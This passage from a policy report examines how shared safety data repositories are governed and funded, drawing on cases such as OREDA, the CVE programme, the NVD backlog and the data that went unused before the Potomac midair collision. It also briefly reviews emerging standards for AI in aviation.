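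General AI standards fill little of this gap. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists standards for managing AI within an organisation, handling AI risks, and testing a neural network's robustness. These can help a developer collect evidence, but they don't establish how much evidence would justify using a model to warn pilots about high ground.

The aviation industry has come closest to a standard for that decision. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked on it together since 2019, and it will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. They began with *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE, 2021), which identified gaps in existing standards, and later agreed on a classification of AI techniques. At a meeting in Brazil in December 2023, about 40 members in person and more than 100 online worked on an early draft,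 according to SAE Update (2024).

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that the standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't change afterwards. Developers will still have to begin with a conventional hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if that assessment gives the software an assurance level above C, the middle of five levels. This excludes the most critical aircraft functions. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. These limits are sensible for a new method, but they exclude many of the uses that would most need a shared method.

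The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The count doesn't separate comments about safety from those about wording, but the committee had to answer them all. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The target then moved to the third quarter of 2026, and in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a target of 31 December. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

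The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly to advise against using it to correct faults, except at the lowest of the standard's four safety levels. The upcoming third edition will clarify how AI fits within the standard's scope but refer readers to other guidance for detailed methods.

ISO and the IEC published a joint technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which nobody can yet identify adequate methods. A developer can use the classes to decide whether a safety argument is feasible, but a technical report contains no requirements, so a company can't claim to comply with it. A joint group has been drafting a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to add requirements.

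Individual industries have addressed AI separately. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, through a procedure that is faster and requires less agreement than the one for a full standard. American and British bodies issued guidance in 2023 on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning in medical devices. The guidance keeps the existing risk management process and adds hazards to look for, such as training data that leave out some groups of patients.

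Regulators are drafting rules before the committees finish their standards. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and still had to respond to the comments by September 2026. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out reinforcement learning and advanced automation, which EASA's own concept paper of June 2026 already covers. If EASA recognises that issue by date, it will need another way to assess those systems until the committee publishes a second.

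## Who governs, runs and pays for a shared repository

A repository starts to go out of date as soon as people stop adding to it, whereas a standards committee can leave a text unchanged for years. A repository needs a funder, an operator that stores and checks the records, a body that sets the rules, contributors and users. One organisation can fill several of these roles. The FAA funds, runs and sets the rules for its Near Midair Collision System, a database of reports about aircraft that came dangerously close to each other in flight. Other repositories divide the roles among several organisations. A few rely on a charity. One of these is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, which depends on donations.

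| Arrangement | Who pays | Who operates it | Who sets the rules | Who contributes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own database (Near Midair Collision System) | FAA | FAA | FAA | Pilots and controllers | The public, for reports up to March 2021 |
| Neutral third party paid by the regulator (ASRS) | FAA | NASA | FAA and NASA | Anyone in aviation | The public |
| Joint government and industry board (ASIAS) | FAA | MITRE | Executive board | Airlines, other operators and the FAA | Members, as combined figures |
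| Members' consortium (OREDA) | Members and subscribers | A hired project manager | Member companies | Member companies | Members in full, subscribers in part |
| Charity or volunteer group (AI Incident Database) | Donors | Staff and volunteers | The charity | Anyone | The public |

A regulator that fills most of the roles can reorganise its databases to save money, as the FDA is doing, but it can also stop publishing without asking anyone. A neutral operator such as NASA makes reporting feel safer, though it depends on one customer's budget.

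A joint board gives contributors a say in how others use their data. Under a 2012 agreement with the ASIAS board, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may request information only about specific accidents involving US airlines. The ASIAS board must approve each request and review the information before the NTSB can publish it, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Airlines might share less without these limits, but the limits also prevent the NTSB from searching the shared data for hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

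### What the rules have to settle

CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers (the organisations that run air traffic control), has a policy for members that pool safety data to compare their performance. The policy requires a third party, called the "data steward", to operate the shared repository.

CANSO deliberately restricts members to using the pooled data to improve safety, and prohibits its use for regulatory oversight, punishment, lawsuits or commercial advantage. For example, a provider bidding to run another country's control towers couldn't use the data to argue that the current provider has too many close calls. Only approved individuals may access the data. Providers can circulate it among their own staff if they mark it as sensitive and control who sees it.

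The rules on release let a member publish its own figures, or figures for a group that don't identify anyone. However, a group average can reveal a member's rate without naming it. Suppose two providers with equal traffic average 6 close calls per 100,000 flights. A provider that knows its own rate is 4 can work out that the other's is 8. CANSO therefore requires a "sufficient number" of providers in each group, but lets each project set the number. That is reasonable, because even a group of ten can reveal one member's rate if that member handles most of the traffic. Providers that want to see one another's identified figures can form a smaller group and sign an agreement.

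The policy's scope includes record retention, but it sets no retention period. Members may want the operator to delete records early, since a court can't demand records that no longer exist, but analysts need old records to see trends. An operator could partly satisfy both by deleting the detailed records after a few years and keeping monthly totals.

CANSO's policy also has no clause on what happens when a member leaves. Each member keeps full ownership of the data it supplied, so a departing provider could argue that the operator must delete that data. In a hypothetical group of ten providers of equal size with an average rate of 5, if a provider with a rate of 14 leaves and takes its history with it, the group's past average drops to 4. A provider with a rate of 4.5 then goes from better than average to worse than average, although no new events have occurred. A clause that lets the operator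 keep de-identified totals after a member leaves would prevent this.

### OREDA, a consortium that collects data as dues

OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data) records how equipment such as pumps, gas detectors and undersea valves fails on oil and gas installations. Engineers use its failure rates in safety studies and maintenance plans. According to OREDA, Norway's petroleum regulator started the project in 1981 to collect data on safety equipment, and a group of oil companies agreed to take it over in 1983.

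The OREDA consortium has always been small, with seven to 11 members at a time up to 2020. *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA)* (Clavé, 2022) lists seven members: Eni, BP, Petrobras, Gassco, Equinor, Modec and TotalEnergies. Their pooled data covered about 18,500 pieces of equipment above water or on land and about 3,000 on the seabed. Each company had one representative on the steering committee, which met monthly by video and twice a year in person.

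Members collect data in phases of about three years, and the fifteenth phase ends in December 2026. At the start of each phase, they agree with the project manager on which equipment to cover, taking users' requests into account. Each company gathers records from its own installations and does a first quality check. The project manager then checks the records more thoroughly and adds them to the anonymised database.

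A company that wants to join OREDA must show that it can supply suitable data and pay an annual fee. OREDA tells applicants that they also owe a "late fee", normally in both money and data, for access to the data already collected. The existing members set the costs unanimously. Non-members can subscribe to part of the database for £305 a year for either surface or subsea equipment, or £505 for both, according to OREDA's *Offshore & onshore reliability data*.

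Companies that do not supply data to OREDA can lose access to the shared data. The French company Total had not collected its own data for the phase that ended in 2014, and Statoil (now Equinor) had supplied a set on its behalf. According to *Offshore & Onshore Reliability Data (OREDA) Collection* (Clavé, 2017), Total then had to either deliver its own data for the next phase and also give Statoil data in return, or leave the consortium and lose access to the data from both phases. Total's managers wanted to stay because OREDA was the company's main source of failure rates for safety studies, so they gave staff two years to build a collection process. The staff concentrated on a few valuable types of equipment, including 36 gas turbines and about 100 of the valve assemblies that sit on undersea wells, and collected enough data to cover 12 years of Total's obligations.

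This works well against free-riding, but only if members can't easily get the data elsewhere and the consortium is willing to expel a large company. It doesn't stop members from leaving by choice. Shell and Engie were members in 2017 but were not on the 2022 list. Each departure raises the cost for the remaining members and removes a source of new records.

Unlike CANSO, OREDA also has a rule for users who leave. People may use its data only while they have access to the database, or once ten years have passed since they lost access. An engineer whose company cancels its subscription apparently can't put an OREDA failure rate into a new fault tree for ten years. The rule protects subscription income but somewhat hinders safety analysis.

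For most of its history, OREDA published its results in printed handbooks, which came out in 1984, 1992, 1997, 2002, 2009 and 2015. An engineer who bought the 2002 edition had to wait seven years for the next one. Online access has since replaced the handbooks, so the consortium can release data without waiting for a new edition, although the data still arrive in three-year phases.

According to OREDA, management of its project has passed from DNV, a Norwegian firm that certifies ships and equipment, to the research institute SINTEF, back to DNV and then to the company OPRAL. During the current phase, the members turned the project into a British not-for-profit company whose directors are employees of the members. The database has continued through several changes of operator, which is easier when the operator works under contract and the members control the data.

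### The near midair collision database after 2021

A repository can stay online after its upkeep has stopped. The FAA's Near Midair Collision System holds 8,781 public records, from January 1987 to March 2021. The NTSB found that the FAA then stopped adding to it because of a software change. The agency still receives reports, but keeps the newer ones in a system for its own safety staff.

Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters around Reagan National Airport from February 2020 to October 2024. They filed them through confidential programmes that the public can't search. A search of the public database in 2024 would have found no recent near collisions there.

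The gap probably made little difference to the 2025 collision, because the public database had only 30 records from around the airport in 34 years and the FAA had far richer data of its own. The danger is that people will take an empty search result as evidence of safety. Moving old records to new software is dull work that adds no features, so a steward should plan and pay for updating the public version as part of the software change. If it can't, it should show the date of the last update beside every search result.

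### The CVE contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw its own identifier, so a software company, a hospital's IT department and the maker of a scanning tool can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, the non-profit that handles the ASIAS data, also runs this list. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

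Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding* reported that CISA extended the CVE contract by 11 months in April 2025, on the day the money was due to run out. CISA later said it would keep paying after that. But ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa* reported that the programme's own board admitted it had not seen the new contract. The board can't plan for a replacement if it doesn't know how long its operator is funded.

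In June 2026, DiMolfetta reported on a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill that would write CISA's role in the programme into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, 2026). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could keep the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, 2026).

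CISA published its own plan in September, promising a "Quality Era" with better governance, wider participation, better data systems and more reliable records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found that experts supported the aims but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said that a growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in a form computers can read, and that the plan won't change this. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already publish many of its suggested measures of success. The plan also has no deadlines, according to IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026).

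Some experts would prefer another organisation to take over because of the budget cuts at CISA. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that the official who led the agency's response to software vulnerabilities is also leaving. The list has survived and MITRE is still being paid, but the list's future still depends on one agency's budget.

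### The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database

A CVE record alone often doesn't show how serious a flaw is or which versions of a product have it. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database add these details, a process they call enrichment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another US agency, runs the database. About 300,000 people used it in one month in early 2026.

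NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. IT Pro quotes a forecast of about 96,000 new CVE records in 2026, and at their 2025 pace the analysts would enrich fewer than half of them. Submissions are growing partly because AI helps researchers find flaws faster.

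The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces the start of the backlog to a late contract and lost funding, not to workload. NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor, under a contract open only to small businesses, and a larger company bought that contractor in 2021. NIST managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contractor by February 2024, but they didn't have a contract in place until May 2024. Meanwhile, CISA did not renew its support, which had been nearly $3.8 million in fiscal year 2023, or about half the database's funding. Enrichment almost stopped, and NIST's leaders took more than a month to find extra money.

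In May 2024, NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. Even a full team of trained analysts who did nothing else could have processed about 5,300, and NIST never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

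NIST also repeated work that others had done. CISA had launched its own enrichment programme in May 2024, using the same contractor, and the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. Much of this involved severity scores, which NIST calculated even when the company reporting the flaw had supplied one. NIST defended the second score as an independent check. In the inspector general's test, however, pairs of specialists rated 69 flaws and agreed on every component of the score for only eight. Agreement on every component is a strict standard, and the specialists lacked NIST's training, but the result suggests that scoring every record again was a poor use of scarce time.

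In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes certain records, including those for critical software, and no longer routinely adds a score to records that already have one. It moved all backlogged records from before March 2026 to a category called "Not Scheduled", which is mostly why the old backlog ended. Setting priorities openly is better than missing every target. Users can ask NIST to enrich a particular record, but a company that runs an unusual product may now have to do the analysis itself.

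### Unfinished accident investigations

A repository can have money, software and staff and still lack the records it needs. Databases of airline accidents depend on investigators in many countries to establish what happened. AVweb reported that by 2025, investigators had completed their work on only 140 of the 268 accidents from 2018 to 2023 that met IATA's criteria. Analysts can include the other 128 in an accident rate, but they can't classify the causes with much confidence.

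Under ICAO's rules, a country should publish its final report within 12 months if possible. If it can't, it should issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. All the accidents in IATA's count were more than a year old by 2025, so the slow pace of normal investigations doesn't explain the whole shortfall. IATA's more recent figure, for accidents from 2019 to 2023, is better, at 63%.

Fatal accidents are more likely to lack a final report. In a separate dataset covering 2020 to 2024, the Flight Safety Foundation found final reports for about 58% of airline accidents but only 41% of fatal ones. An analyst who studies only finished investigations will therefore have too few fatal accidents in the sample. Large investigations take longer, and some countries may lack investigators or prefer not to publish embarrassing findings. IATA can't fix these problems itself, but it could publish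 a list of overdue reports by country and state what share of accidents each analysis of causes covers.

### Cuts to American patient safety programmes

AHRQ, the agency behind the national network of patient safety databases, has lost most of its staff. It had 298 employees in fiscal year 2024 and 103 in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*, which used official personnel data. About three-quarters of its staff left or lost their jobs between the change of president in January 2025 and July 2026.

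CBS News reported in *Trump administration has quietly throttled an agency* that Congress had given AHRQ $345 million for the fiscal year, but the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants. That month, AHRQ told researchers it was stopping at least 104 grants, many of them on patient safety. AcademyHealth (2026), an association of health researchers, later counted 150 awards that the agency had not continued. A health department spokesperson said AHRQ planned a new framework for grants. The gap between budget and spending matters for the CVE list too, because a law that names a steward doesn't guarantee that the steward will spend the money.

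The effect on AHRQ's data collection and repositories, as distinct from research grants, is uneven. The agency cancelled the contract for PSNet, its online library of patient safety research, at the end of March 2025, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Preserving AHRQ Patient Safety Network (PSNet)* (2025). But its database of hospital staff surveys on safety culture was due to accept new data in June 2026, according to HASC's announcement to hospitals in California, *June 1 to 19 Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026).

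The network of patient safety databases already needed more work before most of these losses took effect. *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a September 2025 report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), urged AHRQ to clarify how it protects the data that hospitals send and to use new technology to overcome the network's difficulties. AHRQ agreed with all the recommendations, but it now has at most about a third of its former staff to carry them out.

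### Which arrangements have lasted

ASRS and OREDA, two of the oldest repositories in this report, are funded differently. A regulator has funded ASRS since 1976, while OREDA's members have provided most of its funding since 1981. Both benefit their contributors directly. A pilot who reports to ASRS can usually avoid a penalty, and an oil company that supplies data to OREDA gets its competitors' failure rates in return. These benefits may explain why contributors have kept submitting reports and data.

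We can't conclude much from two survivors without knowing how many similar repositories failed. Suppose that industries had started 40 consortia, regulators had paid for four neutral operators, and two of each were still running. An observer today would see two successes of each kind, even though half the neutral operators and only 5% of the consortia had survived. Survivors are also easier to find, since they have websites and anniversary reports and a failed repository may leave only a dead link. Some failures can be mistaken for survivors. The near midair collision database dates from the 1980s and is still online, so a simple list of old repositories would include it.

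A fairer comparison would take every repository founded in a given decade and count how many under each arrangement still add records. Finding the ones that failed would be difficult, because even the people involved may not know what happened. After the Potomac collision, investigators asked the US Army why it had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data. The chief engineer for the helicopter type said the Army had begun one in the mid-2010s, but he didn't know why it had stopped.

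## From stored data to action

A repository can have money, staff and loyal contributors for decades without preventing any harm. Someone has to identify a hazard in the records, decide what to change, persuade whoever controls the aircraft, route or hospital ward to change it, and check afterwards that the danger has fallen. American aviation has a well-documented success at this, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, and an equally well-documented failure, the collision over the Potomac River.

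### How the Commercial Aviation Safety Team chose its measures

In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people. A White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, and government and industry set up the team that year to achieve it. AeroSafety World (2007) describes the team's methods in an article by Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who had worked with the team for most of the time since it was set up.

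Airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense joined. Each sent a senior official who could commit the organisation to specific actions. Joining was voluntary, but once members agreed on a measure, all of them had to support it.

The team began with the types of accident that killed the most people: flying a working aircraft into the ground, losing control in flight, and crashing during approach or landing. For the first type, analysts took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries and wrote out the sequence of events in each. They marked every point where someone had made a mistake or failed to act, including some the official investigators had not mentioned. They then proposed ways to prevent each problem and scored how well each would work, which gave them a list of 106 possible measures.

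A second group assessed whether each measure was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations, quick enough, achievable without lengthy rulemaking and acceptable to the public. The measures that passed became safety enhancements, each with a detailed plan stating who would do what, by when and at what cost. The 106 measures to prevent flying into the ground and 192 about approach and landing led to 13 projects. By October 2007 the team had 65 projects on all subjects and had finished 40.

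A permanent group of analysts ranks the projects and tracks their effect. They give each past accident a severity score and estimate how much of its risk a project would remove. In an invented example, three past accidents have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, for a total of 1.6. New training would have had a 60% chance of preventing the worst accident and no effect on the others, and half the airlines have adopted it. The training therefore removes 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units of risk, or 19% of the total.

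The group also compares costs with benefits. It estimated that the whole plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million in accident costs every year. The savings estimate depends on the analysts' own effectiveness scores, so it could be too high. Still, the comparison gave the group a reason to reject expensive measures that would add little safety.

The team could study accidents only after they happened, so it gradually turned to less serious events. Its group on runway incursions was the first to do so. The team later also acted on pooled flight data, for example after the ASIAS study of terrain warnings.

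### How much credit the team deserves

The fatality risk of US commercial flying fell 83% from 1998 to 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* gives the same percentage for the period to 2007 but calls it a fall in the fatality rate. The original target used a different measure, the fatal accident rate. GAO, the congressional watchdog, describes that target as 80% fewer fatal accidents per million flight hours. Unlike the accident rate, fatality risk gives less weight to a crash that most people survive.

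The team's own analysts put the reduction at 73% by the end of fiscal year 2007. They used the scoring method to estimate how much of the risk in past accidents the completed work would have removed. The 73% is a forecast of what the measures should achieve, whereas the 83% is the actual reduction in risk, whatever the cause.

The FAA credits the team along with new aircraft, regulations and "other activities", some of which overlap with the team's work. In 2000, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to install better terrain warning equipment by 2005, and the team's plan included the same equipment. Nobody can say how many airlines would have bought it without the order, or whether the FAA would have issued the order without the industry's support.

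Flying was also becoming safer anyway. Werfelman (2024) reports in *Steady Improvement* that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has halved roughly every ten years for five decades. If US airlines had only followed that trend, half the original risk would have remained after ten years. In fact 17% remained, which is about two-thirds below the trend. The team can account for at most that extra reduction, and some of it is due to new regulations and luck. Luck could be important, since the team began after an unusually bad run of accidents and some improvement was likely even if nobody did anything.

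The team probably deserves a substantial part of the credit, because it identified specific causes of accidents and got the organisations that could remove those causes to do so. But the overall percentage is weak evidence for this. A better test would be whether the types of accident that the team tackled early fell before those it tackled later.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's next goal was to halve the remaining fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. To see where that risk lay, the team ranked accident types by the harm they had done to US airlines. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents whose combined harm equals the loss of 13.9 full aircraft. The categories include loss of control, bird strikes and collisions on the ground, but not midair collisions. The team had looked at midair collisions years earlier as one of several "remaining" risks, but a ranking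 based on recent accidents gives a score of zero to any hazard that has caused none.

### What the records showed before the Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching runway 33 at Reagan National Airport collided with an Army helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, which follows the east bank of the river and had a ceiling of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that height above the bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glide path. The gap shrank if the helicopter drifted out over the water, and the route had no defined edge to prevent that.

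In the weeks after the crash, ASIAS analysts searched radar data for airliners and helicopters that had come close to each other near the airport. From October 2021 to December 2024, they found 15,214 events in which the two were less than 1 nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The airport had 944,179 commercial operations in that time, or about 62 for each event. In 85 of the events, all involving an arriving airliner, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

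Most of the 15,214 encounters were not near collisions. Controllers could let aircraft pass this close if a pilot reported seeing the other aircraft and agreed to stay clear of it, and the radar data don't show in which encounters this happened. But the count shows how often safety depended on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, including at night.

Other systems held further warnings:

| Source | Events near the airport | Period | Who had access |
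|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls with helicopters | February 2020 – October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls | January 2011 – August 2023 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls | March 2013 – March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| ASRS | 33 close calls | 1988 – 2024 | The public |
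| Army near-miss reports | None | October 2019 – February 2025 | The Army |
| Airliners' collision warning systems | 5,328 alerts and 78 instructions to climb or descend, all caused by helicopters | 2021 – 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| The FAA's automated risk tool | 874 flagged events | June 2022 – May 2025 | FAA air traffic staff and ASIAS |
| The FAA's radar analysis system | 348 encounters within 500 feet | January 2018 – February 2025 | FAA air traffic staff |

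The pilots' 85 reports are not the 85 closest radar events. The two numbers come from different sources and periods and match by coincidence.

The reports were easy to overlook. Of the 16,116 voluntary reports pilots had filed about the airport, about one in 190 concerned a close call with a helicopter. Controllers' 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. An analyst who ranked problems by the number of reports would have seen many that looked more urgent. But individual reports described the danger clearly. In April 2024, an airline pilot reported to ASRS that a helicopter had passed about 300 feet below his aircraft, that air traffic control had never warned him, and that the airport needed better separation between arriving aircraft and helicopters on the river.

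### Why the warnings did not lead to action

Data sharing around the airport met most of the conditions that people usually credit for aviation's success with shared data. Pilots and controllers could report in confidence, the FAA protected most of them from punishment, a neutral organisation held the pooled records, and ASIAS had more than 250 participants. These conditions help a steward collect data, but here they were not enough to make anyone use it.

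Investigators found that the FAA had no standard measure of when two aircraft are too close. One system counted encounters within 500 feet, another calculated a risk index, and a third relied on the pilot's impression. Analysts therefore couldn't easily tell whether Reagan National was more dangerous than other airports or whether its risk was increasing.

One measure did allow a comparison, but it was falsely reassuring. Near the airport, the warning system issued airliners 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, which put the airport 114th out of 257. But the system doesn't issue these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the measure missed conflicts at the height where the helicopter route crossed the approach. The system's milder alerts continue lower down, but about half the airliners using the airport weren't set up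 to record them for their companies' monitoring programmes.

Limited access to data was another cause. The airline, PSA, checked ASIAS every month, but the figures arrived three to six months late and PSA couldn't see the FAA's radar-based data. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS or ask the FAA for data, although the Department of Defense was a founding member of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. These gaps explain why PSA and the Army missed the danger, but the FAA's air traffic organisation also missed it, despite having access to almost everything in the table.

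The FAA's review method better explains the agency's failure. Its automated tool scanned radar data for risky encounters and sent them to reviewers, who looked at them one at a time and mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. They classed none of the 874 encounters as a near midair collision. The FAA's definition of that term covers aircraft that pass within 500 feet only if a collision was possible, and a manager told investigators that reviewers might judge that possibility differently.

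Reviewing cases individually can hide a hazard even if every judgement is correct. Suppose a reviewer looks at 20 night encounters in which the helicopter pilot reported seeing the airliner. Nobody broke a rule, so she closes all 20. Together, they show an approach path that is safe only as long as no helicopter pilot mistakes other lights for the airliner's. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for finding such patterns, but stopped it after three months to revise it. When the NTSB finished its report in January 2026, the FAA was using the revised version only in limited areas.

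Helicopter operators also didn't know how often they were involved. If a helicopter without a collision warning system triggers an instruction in an airliner, only the airliner's crew hears it. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator. After the crash, one operator learned that its helicopters had triggered such instructions and changed its procedures. It could probably have made this simple change years earlier if someone had passed on the information.

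Some people had recognised the danger without this data. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport formed a working group with helicopter operators. The group proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4 and later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. Members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA didn't move the route. The FAA rejected the hotspots because, it said, the term applied to aircraft movement on the ground and wasn't in the specification for that kind of chart. Investigators also found no evidence that the FAA had carried out the annual helicopter route reviews that its own rules required.

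The Potomac case differs most clearly from the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in its working group. Both groups brought together people from different organisations who understood a hazard. But the safety team's members could commit their organisations to a change, and the team then tracked whether they had made it. The controllers' group was informal, had no written mission, and depended on managers who didn't have to answer. A count of close encounters would have strengthened its case, but the FAA would still have needed someone with the duty to respond and the power to move the route.

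A voluntary programme for airlines might not have solved the problem either, because airlines can retrain pilots or install equipment, but only the FAA could redraw the helicopter route. The new US Aviation Safety Team, which has absorbed the older teams, will face the same difficulty whenever only one government office can fix an issue in its registry.

### What auditors had said about ASIAS

The transport department's inspector general had audited ASIAS twice before the collision. The 2013 audit reported that the system couldn't yet predict risks and that the FAA's own safety inspectors had only limited access to it. The 2021 audit found progress but concluded that the FAA still had to get better at predicting risks, deciding which mattered most, and telling people about them.

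Wider access for inspectors might not have prevented the collision, since they oversee airlines and the fault lay mainly in the design of a helicopter route. The auditors' concern about priorities is more relevant. ASIAS had already identified some risk near two bridges on the river from collision warnings. However, it doesn't examine individual events, and it produces special analyses when participants request them. After the crash, counting the encounters between airliners and helicopters took weeks at most. The programme could probably have produced much the same count a year earlier if someone had asked.

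A steward can reduce this dependence on good questions by running some searches routinely. For example, ASIAS could list the 20 places in the country where different kinds of aircraft most often pass within a set distance of each other, and require the responsible office to explain each one in writing every year. Many would have harmless explanations, but the office responsible for Route 4 would at least have had to say why the arrangement was safe.

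### What has changed since the collision

In its February 2026 letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended an objective definition of a "close proximity encounter" and a public database of these encounters and their locations. It also asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or a collision warning while the data are still available. Prompt notice matters because investigators who examined 366 of these warnings around the airport after the crash could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123.

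The main argument for secrecy, that publication discourages people from coming forward, doesn't apply to a public database of this kind, because radar records an encounter and its location whether or not a pilot reports it. The database would also help organisations that confidential systems leave out, such as airports. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, the head of an association of airport executives said that others sometimes withhold safety information from airports because public-records laws could force the airports to release it. AVweb's *The Close Calls We Don’t Talk About* notes that the airport is often the body best able to change a confusing sign or retrain drivers.

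The main risk is that people will misread the numbers, as they misread reports of deaths after vaccination. A headline about 15,214 close calls would be alarming and mostly wrong. The FAA could reduce this risk by publishing counts for several distance bands, along with the number of flights and whether pilots were responsible for keeping their aircraft apart.

In February, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told senators that the FAA was starting to evaluate its data but had not written a simple definition of a close call, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. In May, the FAA (2026) said it had addressed several recommendations and was considering how to address the rest, but did not mention the database. By September, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to safety recommendations unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to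 safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). One of the 11 concerned ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft.

Congress may force the FAA to act on some of the recommendations. One bill has a section on notifying people of close encounters and analysing the data. In November, House and Senate negotiators agreed in principle to require equipment that displays nearby traffic and sounds an alert, according to CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights*.

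The FAA has made larger changes to how aircraft fly. It removed the dangerous section of Route 4 within two months of the crash. It later stopped controllers at busy airports nationwide from relying on pilots to keep airliners and helicopters apart by sight. According to AIN (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said this decision came from a data analysis that revealed a "structural reliance on visual separation".

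The FAA also began using AI tools in February 2025 to find other places where helicopters and airliners mix. One was near Los Angeles, where aircraft circling Van Nuys Airport came close to airliners landing at Burbank. The FAA lowered the Van Nuys circuit by 200 feet as a trial, without an accident at that airport to prompt it. Preliminary data showed fewer collision warnings among the Burbank arrivals, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026. It did not publish the counts when it announced the decision, so the size of the effect is unclear.

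Some of the hazards around Reagan National remain, according to *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, a news release from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine dated 18 November 2026. The committee, whose study Congress had requested, found that the FAA had not consistently used the information it had to spot new hazards or to check whether its corrections worked. The agency often corrected a breach of procedure without asking what had made the breach likely, which fits the NTSB's account of how reviewers handled the 874 flagged events.

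The committee also found that the Army's risk assessment for the helicopter's flight did not explicitly list a collision with a civilian aircraft as a hazard. It recommended that the FAA and the Army meet regularly to deal with the risks they share. It also wants Congress to order a public assessment of the airport's safety and capacity before allowing additional flights there. A second study will cover the records of close calls involving military aircraft. The Air Current reported that the inspector general planned to start an audit of the FAA's safety management and data sharing by September 2026.

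### Whether reporting makes hospitals safer

Hospitals provide a broader test, because thousands of them have collected incident reports for decades. In 2015, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey published a review of 43 studies of incident reporting in the *Milbank Quarterly*. They found some evidence that reports led hospitals to change how they worked, for example by altering a procedure, but little evidence that patients then suffered less harm. They also found no strong evidence that reporting systems worked better than other ways of finding errors.

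This doesn't prove that reporting is useless, because few researchers have measured harm reliably both before and after a reporting system began. They can't get that measurement from report counts, so they would need an independent one, such as a yearly review of a random sample of patients' records.

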